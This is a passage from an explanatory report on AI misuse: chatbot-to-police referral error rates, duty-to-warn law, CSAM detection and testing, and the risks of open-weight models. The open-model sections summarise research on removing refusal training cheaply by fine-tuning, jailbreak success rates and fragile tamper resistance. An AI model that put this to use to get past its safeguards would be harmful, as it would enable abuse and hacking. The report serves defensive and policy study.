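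OpenAI did not tell the BBC why it left the replies out. Privacy is an unlikely reason, because the man's own messages reveal more about him than the replies would. Marple said in the article The Star reprinted, months before the BBC's report, that OpenAI was reluctant to volunteer evidence that could reflect poorly on its technology. Nobody has shown that this was the reason in Brazil. Still, a company that can choose to hand over only the user's messages can hide its product's part in a crime.

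Andrade also said this was only the third case in Brazil that began with a report from an AI system. If he is right, very few of OpenAI's referrals had reached Brazil by then.

### Why most referrals could be wrong

OpenAI has not said how many of its referrals concern people who are dangerous. Even a careful company could be wrong in most of its referrals, as an example with invented numbers shows.

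Suppose a billion people use a service, 100 of them are planning an attack, and an automated system flags 90% of the planners and 0.01% of everyone else. Reviewers then receive the accounts of 90 planners and about 100,000 harmless people. If they confirm 90% of the flags on planners and 1% of the flags on harmless people, the company reports 81 planners and about 1,000 harmless people to the police. About one report in 13 concerns a planner, even though the company reports only about one harmless user in a million.

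In general, the share of referrals that are right is

a·s / (a·s + h·f)

where a is the number of planners, s is the share of them that the company reports (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81), h is the number of harmless users, and f is the share of those that it reports (0.0001 × 0.01 = 0.000001). The table shows what happens when one or two of the invented numbers change.

| Change to the example | Planners reported | Harmless people reported | Referrals that are right |
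|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 1,000 | 7% |
| The system catches 99% of planners | 89 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Reviewers keep 0.1% of false flags | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Reviewers keep 0.1% of false flags, but only half of the true ones | 45 | 100 | 31% |
| 1,000 users are planning an attack | 810 | 1,000 | 45% |

Catching more of the planners barely changes the result because there are so few of them. Better review changes it a lot, unless reviewers become so strict that they also dismiss many real threats.

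The number of planners matters just as much, and the example may be unfair to OpenAI because the company's referrals are not limited to mass attacks. The two cases it has publicised concern a son and a former girlfriend, and threats against relatives and partners are far more common than mass shootings. On the other hand, the harmless conversations that reach a reviewer are those that looked dangerous enough for the software to flag. Marple mentions fiction writers, people engaging in fantasy, and researchers who invent credible threats to see how chatbots respond. Reviewers may wrongly keep more than 1% of these conversations.

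It isn't always clear whether a referral was right. If the allegations in the Florida case are true, the report exposed a stalker, whether or not he would ever have attacked the woman. If the police visit someone who then never hurts anybody, the visit may have stopped them, or they may have been harmless anyway.

Whether one in 13 is good enough depends on what the police do next. Most people would probably accept a dozen unnecessary phone calls to prevent one murder, but locking up a dozen harmless people for 54 days each would be much harder to defend.

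### Whether developers should have a duty to warn

Therapists in many US states already have a duty to protect people whom their patients threaten. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who briefly detained Poddar and released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and about two months later he killed her. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, that may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step.

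Like that psychologist, a chatbot developer may be the only one that knows about a threat. Patricia Peck, a Brazilian specialist in digital law, argues that a company has an ethical duty to act, and sometimes a legal one, once a conversation points to a particular victim, available means and an immediate risk. Marple wants lawmakers to go further and require suspicious-activity reports like those banks file about possible financial crime. He thinks the police should decide which threats are credible, rather than employees of a company that a report may embarrass.

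The comparison with therapists has limits. A therapist knows the patient and can ask another question, while a reviewer at OpenAI reads a stranger's words afterward. A therapist also has perhaps a few dozen patients rather than a billion users, so the same error rate produces far fewer false alarms. And in Poddar's case, someone did tell the police, but he still killed Tarasoff. A developer could meet a duty to file reports without making sure that anyone warns the person in danger.

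A badly designed duty could also make the reports less useful. If a company faces penalties for missing an attacker but none for reporting a harmless novelist, its safest policy is to report every flag. In the invented example, the police would then receive about 100,000 names, including 90 planners, or roughly one in 1,100. Compared with reporting only after review, this policy would report nine more planners and about 99,000 more harmless people. Mike German, a former FBI agent and civil liberties advocate, warns that more reports might overwhelm the police. The best reply is that a law could use a narrow trigger like Peck's and require only reasonable care, as the California court did.

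Zadig believes companies should act on threats they find, but says that a legal requirement to do so could turn them into agents of the government. Their searches of users' messages might then count as unreasonable searches under the US Constitution. Lawmakers could partly avoid this by requiring companies to report what they find without requiring them to look, as US law does for child sexual abuse material. But companies could then look less to avoid having to report.

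Privacy is the broadest objection. Staff in the example read the conversations of 100,000 harmless people to find 90 planners. These conversations can be as intimate as anything people tell a doctor, but they lack the same legal protection, which Altman has called a "huge issue", according to KEYT. Supporters can answer that developers already scan chats to enforce their own rules, so reporting a threat adds no new surveillance. That argument is weaker if a law imposes heavy penalties for failing to report, because every developer would then have a reason to scan more closely and keep conversations for longer.

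The police can also make a crisis worse. One of the Brazilian farmer's messages described provoking officers into killing him, and sending armed police to someone in that state is dangerous for everyone. Doing nothing could also have been dangerous, especially for his son. Fernandes warns against routinely opening investigations based only on an AI's assessment, but accepts that the decision to report the farmer was understandable because the apparent target was a specific child.

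For less urgent cases, a developer could contact someone other than the police. Constantin reports that since July 2026, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it closes a teenager's account over violence, and that it is working on alerts for temporary suspensions. In April it announced a feature that would let adults choose someone for the company to contact when they may need support. A relative can ask the user what is wrong without involving armed police, but alerting a relative would be a poor choice when that person might be the target. The Tumbler Ridge attacker, for example, killed her mother and half-brother first.

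Finally, people who are afraid of their own violent thoughts may stop telling a chatbot about them if they expect the police to find out. The chatbot then couldn't suggest getting help, and the developer would get no warning. The economist Griffin Edwards estimated in 2014 that laws requiring therapists to warn about dangerous patients had increased homicides in US states by about 5%, which suggests that a duty to warn could cause deaths as well as prevent them. The effect is surprisingly large, since most killers are probably not in therapy, and it may not carry over to chatbots, which can't offer the treatment that therapists can.

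Suspects still tell chatbots a great deal, as supporters of referrals can point out. One reason, according to a person quoted by KEYT, is that suspects believe nobody else will see their conversations. Fewer will believe this as referrals become better known.

### Existing laws and Canada's response

Article 18 of the European Union's Digital Services Act already applies to hosting services, which store information that users provide. A service must promptly tell the authorities if it becomes aware of information that makes it suspect someone has committed, or is likely to commit, a crime that threatens a person's life or safety. Suspicion is a lower threshold than the imminent and credible risk that OpenAI requires. Legislators wrote the law mainly with services such as social networks and online marketplaces in mind, and it is less clear whether a private conversation with a chatbot counts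 as hosting.

In Canada, ministers threatened OpenAI with a new law. Solomon called the company's executives to Ottawa after the Tumbler Ridge shooting and said afterwards that they had offered no substantial new safety protocols. The justice minister, Sean Fraser, said the government would regulate if the company did not change, according to *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026). OpenAI's letter followed within days and promised direct points of contact with Canadian police, The Logic reported, as well as openness about what OpenAI reports to them. So far, the public has received little more than the figure of 200.

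Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, would rather have more transparency from AI companies than more reports to the police. The two are compatible. If a law required companies to report users to the police but not to publish the outcomes of those reports, nobody could check whether the requirement was working.

If Canada does create a duty, it could draw on an existing Supreme Court ruling about what "imminent" means. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), the court allowed an exception to lawyer-client confidentiality when there is a clear, serious and imminent threat to an identifiable person or group. It held that the threat must create a sense of urgency but does not always need a date. By that definition, a plan to attack a named place could justify a call to the police even if the attack was eight months away.

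## How developers detect and block child sexual abuse material

Federal law requires US companies to report CSAM they find, whereas they can mostly decide for themselves whether to report a threat of violence. Developers first try to keep CSAM out of their training data, users' uploads and their models' answers. They can't test these safeguards by trying to generate abuse images, because making one is a crime.

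### Cleaning the training data

Image models learn from large collections of pictures, many from the public web, and some of those pictures show the abuse of real children. According to its *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), OpenAI removes such images before training and reports the confirmed ones. The removal is meant to keep the model from learning to make CSAM. Amazon's scans of its training data, which produced the false reports to NCMEC, had the same purpose. Amazon says it improved its detection system in 2026 and substantially reduced false positives, but gives no new error rate.

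Removing abuse images from the training data isn't enough, because a model may still produce such material by combining what it learned about children from family snapshots with what it learned about sex from adult pornography.

To keep an image generator from combining what it learns from pictures of children and from adult sexual content, a developer would have to remove one or the other from the training data. Few would remove the children, because parents, teachers and advertisers all want pictures with children in them. Removing adult sexual content does much less harm to a general-purpose product, but no filter finds all of it. If 1% of a collection of two billion pictures were sexual and a filter caught 99% of those, 200,000 would remain, which may still be enough for the model to learn from. Filtering the training data also has no effect on photographs that users upload later.

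### Matching known images

Developers find known abuse images in training data and uploads with a perceptual hash, a short code that is computed from an image and stays nearly the same when someone resizes or lightly edits the image. An ordinary file fingerprint changes completely if one pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. A simple way to compute a perceptual hash is to shrink the image to a small grid of grey squares, then record a 1 for each square brighter than average and a 0 for each of the others. Resizing an image hardly changes which parts are bright, so most of the code stays the same.

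NCMEC and the IWF keep lists of codes for images already identified as abuse, so a developer can search for those images without holding copies. Its software computes the code of each file and counts how many digits differ from each code on the list. Suppose the codes have eight digits and the software accepts up to two differences:

| File | Code | Differences from the known image | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
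| Known abuse image | 10110010 | – | – |
| Resized copy | 10110110 | 1 | Match |
| Unrelated picture | 01011101 | 7 | No match |

Eight digits would be far too few in practice. Only 256 such codes exist, and 37 of them differ from any given code in at most two digits, so about one unrelated picture in seven would match by chance.

Longer codes make accidental matches much rarer, but the number of differences allowed still matters a lot. Suppose unrelated pictures had random 64-digit codes and the list contained a million entries. Software that allowed five differences would wrongly match about one picture in two million, but if it allowed ten, it would wrongly match about one in a hundred. Real pictures don't have random codes, so actual rates would differ, but the example shows how a loose setting like Amazon's can produce so many false matches.

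Hash matching can find only images that someone has already identified. ROOST, which makes free safety software for online services, points out in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) that newly created material matches no existing hash. The matching software therefore treats a new AI-made image like the unrelated picture in the table, however obvious the abuse would be to a person.

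Once somebody finds a new image, a hotline can add its code to a list. NCMEC offers a list specifically for AI-made CSAM, according to OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* for developers who build on its models. Listing an image helps stop copies from spreading, but the offender who made it can keep making images that are not on any list.

### Blocking requests and uploaded photographs

Written requests for CSAM are the easiest to block because no legitimate user needs the result. OpenAI combines refusal training with classifiers that check text, images and audio as people use the service, and with blocklists from the IWF and other partners, according to its *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025). It also offers other developers a general moderation tool with a text-only category for sexual content involving under-18s, but warns them not to treat the tool as a substitute for dedicated CSAM detection.

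Uploaded pictures give users more ways to misuse a model. When OpenAI (2025) introduced a new image generator in March 2025, it said that features such as modifying uploaded pictures and producing images that look like photographs could create new risks. OpenAI has also seen users upload CSAM to ChatGPT and ask for detailed descriptions of it, or include it in sexual role-play.

The company checks uploads against lists of known abuse images. In 2025 it was also using a classifier from Thorn, a US non-profit that develops child-protection technology, to look for abuse images not on the lists.

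Neither check would or should flag an ordinary school photograph. To stop someone from sexualising it, the service has to analyse the photograph together with the instruction and determine whether the person shown is a child. If it misclassifies a 16-year-old as an adult, it may produce CSAM.

A developer can avoid much of this difficulty by refusing to sexualise photographs of any real person. The rule would also protect adults, who also appeared in Grok's sexualised images.

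### Recognising new images

The service can also check each picture the model makes before the user sees it. This check needs a classifier, because a new picture has no match on a hash list. Like the text classifiers described earlier, an image classifier can miss abuse or flag something harmless, such as a photograph a parent took to show a doctor a child's rash.

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier for detecting child sexual abuse material that approved organisations can use for free. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI says it is the first widely available classifier with a separate signal for whether an image may be AI-made. The signal could help police work out whether a child in a picture is real, but if it wrongly marks a real image as AI-made, police could give that child lower priority.

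NCMEC helped OpenAI train and test the classifier on images from past cases, under restricted access. OpenAI published a model card, a document that describes how a model works and how well it performs. The table combines results from OpenAI and three companies that tried the tool early.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, pictures uploaded by users | 48% fewer flags than the old tool, for about the same number of abuse images |
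| fal | Reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new CSAM |
| invideo AI | One in four flagged cases led to a ban |
| SafetyKit | Found 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children |
| OpenAI, abuse images tagged as Black | Found 61.3% |
| OpenAI, abuse images tagged as other racial groups | Found 84.5% to 90.3%, depending on the group |

OpenAI also says that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse as before. This follows from the first result, since flags fell by 48% but still included the same number of abuse images, which makes each flag 1.9 times as likely to be right (1 ÷ 0.52). The increase doesn't show how often flags are right, because the share could have risen from 5% to about 10%, or from 45% to about 90%. Either way, reviewers have roughly half as many images to check, and almost all of the images no longer flagged are harmless.

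The companies' figures measure different things. fal's 72% is the share of its strongest flags that were correct, while SafetyKit's 90% is the share of a particular kind of abuse that its tool found. invideo AI's figure is the hardest to interpret, because a case that didn't lead to a ban may have been a false positive or a less serious violation.

The classifier's most worrying result is the racial gap. It would miss 387 of every 1,000 abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 97 to 155 in the other groups. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, say OpenAI should investigate the cause and show improvement. They expect other companies' classifiers to have similar biases, but those companies publish no model cards, so nobody can check this or tell whether OpenAI's tool is better or worse than its competitors.

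Rodriguez and colleagues give OpenAI a lot of credit for its openness, though at least one of them, Camille François, works with ROOST, which connected its own software to the classifier for the launch. Their main point is still sound, because publishing the figures lets a safety team learn about the gap and lower its threshold or add human review.

ROOST notes that the model card also shows weaker performance on images of the youngest children, and that OpenAI had not yet tested the classifier on video. The lack of video testing is a large gap, since videos made up 43% of the AI-made material the IWF identified in 2025.

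Results from a test set may also look much better than results on a live service. Suppose a classifier finds 85% of abuse images and wrongly flags one harmless picture in 1,000. If half the pictures in a test are abuse images, 99.9% of the classifier's flags will be right. On a service where one upload in 10,000 is an abuse image, only about 8% of its flags will be right.

Some developers also mark the images their models make so that others can tell where they came from. Amazon puts an invisible watermark in every image from its own models and by default attaches content credentials, a record of the image's origin. The video developer Runway also uses content credentials, but says in *Our Approach to Child Safety* that they are not a complete solution to misuse. An image without a mark could be a photograph or come from a model that doesn't add one.

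### Warnings, bans and reports

In September 2025 OpenAI said it immediately banned anyone who uploaded CSAM or tried to generate it, and reported them to NCMEC. When the person uses the model through another company's app, OpenAI tells that company and gives it a chance to ban them. If the company doesn't fix a persistent problem on its app, OpenAI bans the company. OpenAI has also begun exchanging warning signs with other technology companies through a programme called Lantern, which could make it harder for offenders to move between services.

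In November 2026 OpenAI announced a milder first step for people who try to find abusive material through ChatGPT. OpenAI interrupts them with a warning about the consequences and information on where to get help. It also removes the conversation and pauses their access to ChatGPT for 24 hours, but keeps specialist support available. Repeated attempts can lead to longer pauses and eventually to a closed account or a report to the authorities.

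A warning could stop someone who is only starting to look for this material, whereas an immediate ban might send them to another service without any help. But a committed offender who gets a warning learns that OpenAI has noticed them, possibly before the police know anything. OpenAI took advice from groups that work to prevent abuse and from researchers who evaluated an earlier trial of deterrent messages. The warnings in ChatGPT are too new for anyone to know whether they change what people do.

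US law requires an online service to report apparent CSAM to the CyberTipline as soon as reasonably possible after learning of it, and to preserve what it reported for a year. The law doesn't require services to look for the material, and one that never looks may have very little to report. According to ROOST, a small group of companies makes the overwhelming majority of reports, while thousands of registered services report too little or nothing.

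ROOST blames much of this on a lack of affordable tools. Google already gave approved partners free tools to detect known abuse videos and previously unidentified abuse images and videos, according to WeProtect Global Alliance's *A vital new resource in the fight against child sexual abuse material*. But detection tools are only useful if someone can act on what they flag. To get OpenAI's classifier, an organisation must be able to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. ROOST's free software, Coop, lets organisations do both.

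ROOST has an interest in recommending its own product, but its explanation is plausible for a start-up with no safety staff. The explanation is less convincing for a large company like xAI, whose reports to NCMEC often contained too little information to locate the offence. OpenAI advises developers to include internet addresses and device identifiers, which help NCMEC send a report to the right police force.

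### What OpenAI's report count measures

OpenAI made 947 CyberTipline reports in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the first half of 2025, about 79 times as many, according to WIRED's *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* shows 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, 69% more than a year earlier.

Growth in the number of users could explain part of the increase, but probably not most of the jump in 2025. Even if the number of users had quadrupled, reports per user would have risen about twentyfold. New features may account for some of the rest. The image generator that OpenAI launched in March 2025 gave people a new reason to upload photographs, and gave OpenAI more pictures to check. The company may also have become better at detecting abuse, or started reporting cases it would previously only have blocked. The totals alone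 don't show whether the number of offenders also rose.

Like NCMEC's totals, OpenAI's figures don't show how many abuse images AI models produced, because OpenAI reports uploads and requests even when its systems block them.

The number of images reported doesn't show how many people were involved, because several images can come from one account. Amazon says its photo-storage service reported 21,437 images from 3,069 accounts in 2025, an average of about seven per account.

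Comparing companies is just as difficult. Runway made 516 reports in all of 2025, fewer than OpenAI now makes in an average day. Runway may have fewer users, attract fewer offenders or miss more of them. If a company improved its detection, its total could rise even while abuse on its service fell.

### Why testing a model can be a crime

If a tester gets a chatbot to write malware, the developer can study the result and fix the problem, but a tester who gets a model to produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM) has created an illegal image. OpenAI says US law prohibits testing models with CSAM in this way, even if the material is simulated.

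Legal limits on testing make developers' reassurances about CSAM hard to evaluate. For example, Amazon says it isn't aware of any case in which its models generated CSAM, but this would be stronger evidence if its staff could legally test extensively whether the models can be made to generate it.

Developers rely on indirect evidence of whether an image model can produce child sexual abuse material. OpenAI and NCMEC used restricted images from past cases to test a classifier that detects abuse, which shows how well the classifier recognises abuse but not whether an image model will produce it. Developers can also check whether a model refuses written requests, as long as the test stops before the model makes a picture. They can also test separately whether the model can produce adult sexual images and ordinary pictures of children. If it can do both, the developer should assume that it may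 be able to combine them. That is a good reason to add safeguards, but it doesn't show whether they work.

Real attempts by users provide more direct evidence. OpenAI's staff review what its classifiers flag and can use what they learn to improve the safeguards. But this evidence comes only after release, when a failure may already have harmed a child, and it leaves out whatever the classifiers missed.

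The United Kingdom's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received royal assent on 29 April, allows for direct testing of AI safeguards by letting ministers make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to the relevant offences. The government argued that developers otherwise can't identify when their safeguards fail or verify that a fix works. The measure is for designated AI companies and child safety organisations, according to *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online* (Jacques, 2026).

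The Act protects testers only once ministers have made the regulations and authorised those testers. Only certain provisions of the Act came into force on 29 June, according to the law firm DWF's briefing *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026).

The IWF welcomed the plan to let bodies like itself test models, but wants the government to make companies test them before release. Permission helps developers who already want to find problems, but a careless developer could choose not to ask for it. In a survey for the IWF in March 2026, 78% of British adults agreed that companies should have to test for AI-related harms before release, although the question wasn't specifically about CSAM.

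OpenAI has supported a New York bill that it says would clearly protect responsible efforts to detect and reduce AI-made CSAM. Such a law could reduce the risk of prosecution under New York law, but a state can't exempt anyone from federal law. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* also asks states to define CSAM to include AI-made and altered images, and to encourage safety work by responsible companies. States would need to do both, because a wider definition without an exemption for testers would make more kinds of safety testing illegal.

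A testing exemption would need strict limits on who can make the images, where they keep them and when they delete them. Otherwise an offender could claim to be a researcher, or a legitimate laboratory could leak new abuse images. The case for accepting those risks is strongest for models that anyone will be able to download, because the developer can't fix copies already on other people's computers.

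## What changes when anyone can download the model

When a developer fixes a fault in a hosted model, every user gets the fix. If people have downloaded the weights, only those who choose to install the new version get it, and an offender who benefits from the fault will keep the old one. Screening, bans and reports depend on the developer running the model. Without them, the only safeguards left are those the developer built in during training, by teaching the model to refuse and by leaving dangerous material out of its data.

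Users can undo refusal training by fine-tuning the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes refusal training as often easy to reverse for anyone who has the weights. In 2023 Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish reported cutting the refusal rate of Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model to about 1% for less than $200.

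The largest open models are now far bigger, so altering one probably costs more. But only one person has to pay, because anyone can then download the altered copy. If the work cost $20,000 and 10,000 people used the result, the cost would be $2 per user.

Some open models can be misused with little alteration. The US standards agency NIST reported that the safeguards on Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot, did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking in tests by the US and UK governments. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, examined a model from another Chinese developer, Z.ai. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The team works for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but AISI also met little resistance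 when it tested two other open models.

Someone who downloads a model may not be able to run it. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the model. Even at half a byte each, they would need 1.4 terabytes of memory, nearly 90 times what a 16-gigabyte laptop has. A criminal who wants to use a model that large has to rent powerful computers or pay a company that runs open models for customers. That company could screen requests and close accounts much as a developer does, but the criminal can look for one that doesn't. Smaller language models and many image generators run on an ordinary home computer, where no company can see what they produce.

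### What is known about misuse of open models

The evidence is clearest for CSAM. The IWF calls open models the "tool of choice" for offenders who make it with AI, because the models run locally and nobody moderates the requests. Its analysts found 202 fine-tuned models on one dark web forum, and these almost certainly started from published models.

Members of such forums also exchange collections of training images, and some threads for sharing models have tens of thousands of views, though one person may account for many of them. The files that adapt a model to a particular child or act are small and work without an internet connection, so copies that offenders have downloaded still work after the page hosting them is removed. The IWF thinks there are probably many more of these models than it can find, since offenders also keep them offline and send them over encrypted networks.

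There is very little public evidence of how much criminals use open models for theft. The most detailed cases come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which can see only what people do with their own models and have no logs of what thieves do with open models from other developers. Anthropic's latest cases also end in August 2026, the month Z.ai released GLM-5.3 and before Moonshot published its strongest model.

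Open models can do some of the work of hacking. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, using about $1,000 worth of computing. Open models can also be cheap to use. AISI estimated that one long hacking test cost roughly $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 with Claude Opus 4.5.

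Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, expects more break-ins run largely by AI as criminals gain private use of such models. But many of the criminals Anthropic caught evidently still thought a hosted model was worth the risk of a ban. Some used stolen keys, so they paid nothing. Others may have switched to an open model after a ban without Anthropic knowing.

Nobody has publicly linked any of the five attacks described earlier to a downloaded model. Four of the attackers used ChatGPT, and investigators of the Palm Springs bombing said only that the bomber had used an AI chat application. Low use of downloaded models is a more convincing explanation for this lack of known cases than it is for theft, because police usually search an attacker's devices and might well find a model there. Still, five cases are too few to estimate a rate, and police search the devices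 only after the attack. OpenAI flagged the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account eight months before she killed anyone, but it would have had no account to flag if she had been using a model on her own computer.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A developer can try to prevent a model from learning what an offender needs. An offender who removes the model's refusals then gets less help from it.

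Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a version of Kimi K3 with much more training. As Maier explains, the company had noticed its model getting steadily better at hacking. It traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security exercises in the reinforcement learning. For the open release, it removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

Moonshot then measured how often the model could build a working attack on recently disclosed flaws in real software. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports these scores from the company's own test:

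| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro with the hacking material left in | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But K3.1 Pro would otherwise have gained 57.2 points over K3, and the removal reduced that gain by only 9.5 points, about a sixth. This is probably because finding a flaw to repair it takes many of the same skills as exploiting it. A developer can't remove all of those skills and still have a good programming model.

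Moonshot wanted to avoid an open release that pushed hacking ability beyond what was already available, not to make the model harmless. It says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, and independent results broadly support that. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, and AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) finds the two models about level on three simulated networks. Neither completed AISI's hardest network.

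The with-and-without comparison is useful, but only Moonshot has made it. It also doesn't show whether someone could restore the lost ability with further training.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained language models from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats, then tried to teach the models the missing material. The models substantially resisted learning it through 10,000 training steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights) on 300 million tokens of such text. Safeguards added after the main training had lasted less than a tenth as long. The team found no loss of unrelated abilities from the filtering.

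These models had 6.9 billion parameters, about 400 times fewer than Kimi K3, and a larger model might work out more of the missing knowledge from the remaining training data. The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in a prompt or through a search tool. Filtering therefore does more to stop a person who doesn't know where to start than one who has the right documents and wants help understanding them.

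This approach suits biology, because most people don't need the dangerous parts of the subject, but it doesn't suit fraud, because scammers need the same abilities as legitimate users. For example, a romance scammer and a novelist may both need a model that can write affectionately in Indonesian.

A developer can leave child sexual abuse images and most adult sexual images out of the training data, so an offender has to supply them. This is a real obstacle for a teenager with a classmate's photograph, but a much smaller one for forum members who already swap training images. Any of those members can adapt the model and share it with the rest.

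### Making safeguards harder to remove

Researchers have also tried to make models tamper-resistant, so that fine-tuning either fails to remove the safeguards or makes the model useless. O'Brien and colleagues say that methods applied after the main training have struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning. Even a few thousand steps would take a determined person only modest effort.

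Tamper resistance is also easy to overestimate. Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined published defences in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) and found that small changes to the test could make a fragile safeguard look durable. A research team can try only the attacks it thinks of, while thousands of people can experiment with a published model for years, and if one of them succeeds, the developer can't patch the copies people have already downloaded.

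These methods may still be worth using. A safeguard that takes a specialist two weeks to remove will stop many people who would have removed a weaker one in an evening, at least until the specialist shares the modified model. A developer should also try to remove its own safeguards before it publishes the weights, while it can still act on what it learns.

### Hosting sites, app stores and payment firms

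Once a model is public, companies other than its developer can still make it harder to find and profit from. Sites that host model files can refuse models adapted for abuse, remove those that people report, and ban the people who upload them.

In May 2025, a large site for sharing image models banned models made to imitate real people after pressure from payment companies, according to the technology news outlet 404 Media. The outlet later found that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to another hosting site. The ban shows that payment companies can influence a hosting site, but also that a ban by one site mostly moves the files to other sites. If the main sites shared perceptual hashes of models' sample pictures, or ordinary hashes of the model files, they could at least block exact copies.

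App stores can remove a nudify app whichever model it runs on. Removal matters most for children and other casual users, who would not install a model themselves. But the stores' checks can fail, as they did when Apple and Google both approved the fraudulent dating apps, and the operator of a nudify app can also offer the service on a website.

Payment firms can put pressure on anyone who wants to be paid by card. The IWF has found adverts on the open web for AI-made abuse material and for courses in making it. But one seller whose advert it quotes accepted only a cryptocurrency, and members of dark web forums mostly share their models for free. Pressure from payment firms is therefore likely to hurt the nudify businesses much more than the forums.

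### How far behind open models are

Open models usually reach a given level of ability some months after closed ones. A safeguard that works only on hosted models can therefore keep a new ability from criminals for about that long.

Estimates of the lag differ partly because researchers measure different abilities. AISI and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only hacking. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares how long a task open and closed models can handle. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts back to the day a public closed model first reached an open model's overall score.

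| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average from January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| Raschka | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days when the weights came out, 93 days by 3 December |

Raschka's two figures for the same model differ because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. Both figures start from public release dates, and a developer may have had an equally strong model privately for some time before that.

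For most of 2025, AISI measured open models as 6 to 10 months behind closed ones in hacking. The gap had narrowed by July 2026, and in December AISI judged that it had broadly held since July. Both open and closed models had become much more capable, though. In July, AISI could not say whether open models would match the large jump that two closed models had made in April, but by November anyone could download one that had.

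The few months by which open models lag behind closed ones protect against some harms more than others. Open models already write messages fluent enough for scammers and make pictures realistic enough for offenders, so the lag gives little protection against either, although the IWF expects offenders to keep gaining from improvements that appear first in closed models.

For hacking, the months before a downloadable model catches up matter more. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. GLM-5.3, which can also build complete attacks by itself, followed in August. Z.ai slightly extended the defenders' head start by first giving the model only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*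 (2026). About four months is a short time to repair that many flaws and get the repairs onto people's computers.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of five English-speaking countries as a sign that they no longer think anyone can keep AI's hacking abilities from people who would misuse them. That view is probably right over a year or more. But calling the debate moot goes too far, because defenders used the delay before these abilities spread to find flaws that criminals might otherwise have found first.

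Safeguards on hosted models also remain somewhat useful after open models become as capable, because many people don't switch. After OpenAI banned her, the Tumbler Ridge attacker opened another ChatGPT account. Someone in her position may want a familiar chatbot more than an unrestricted one. A professional extortionist, who loses money whenever a developer closes an account, has a much stronger reason to switch to an open model.

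### The dispute over open release

Supporters of open models point to people whom hosted services serve badly. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster building speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. The licence leaves the recordings with the communities that provided them. Farmers in East Africa can photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on their phone without a signal. Mozilla campaigns for open technology, so it chose appealing examples, but a large company would have little reason to build either product.

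Privacy is another strong argument for open models. A hospital can run one without sending patients' records to anyone, and a person can discuss an illness or a frightening thought without a stranger reviewing the conversation. The lack of monitoring helps offenders, but it also protects harmless users whom a hosted service would wrongly flag.

Open weights also let people build on a model without depending on its developer. AISI notes that a provider can't change or withdraw a model that users already have, and that some safety research, including AISI's own, requires access to the weights. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) adds that open weights let small companies use advanced technology without a prohibitive investment, which increases competition.

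Open models also help defenders. Moonshot argues that they help teams check old software that rarely gets a security review. Fasano and colleagues think GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase what criminals can do, but they accept that the model can also help people secure their systems.

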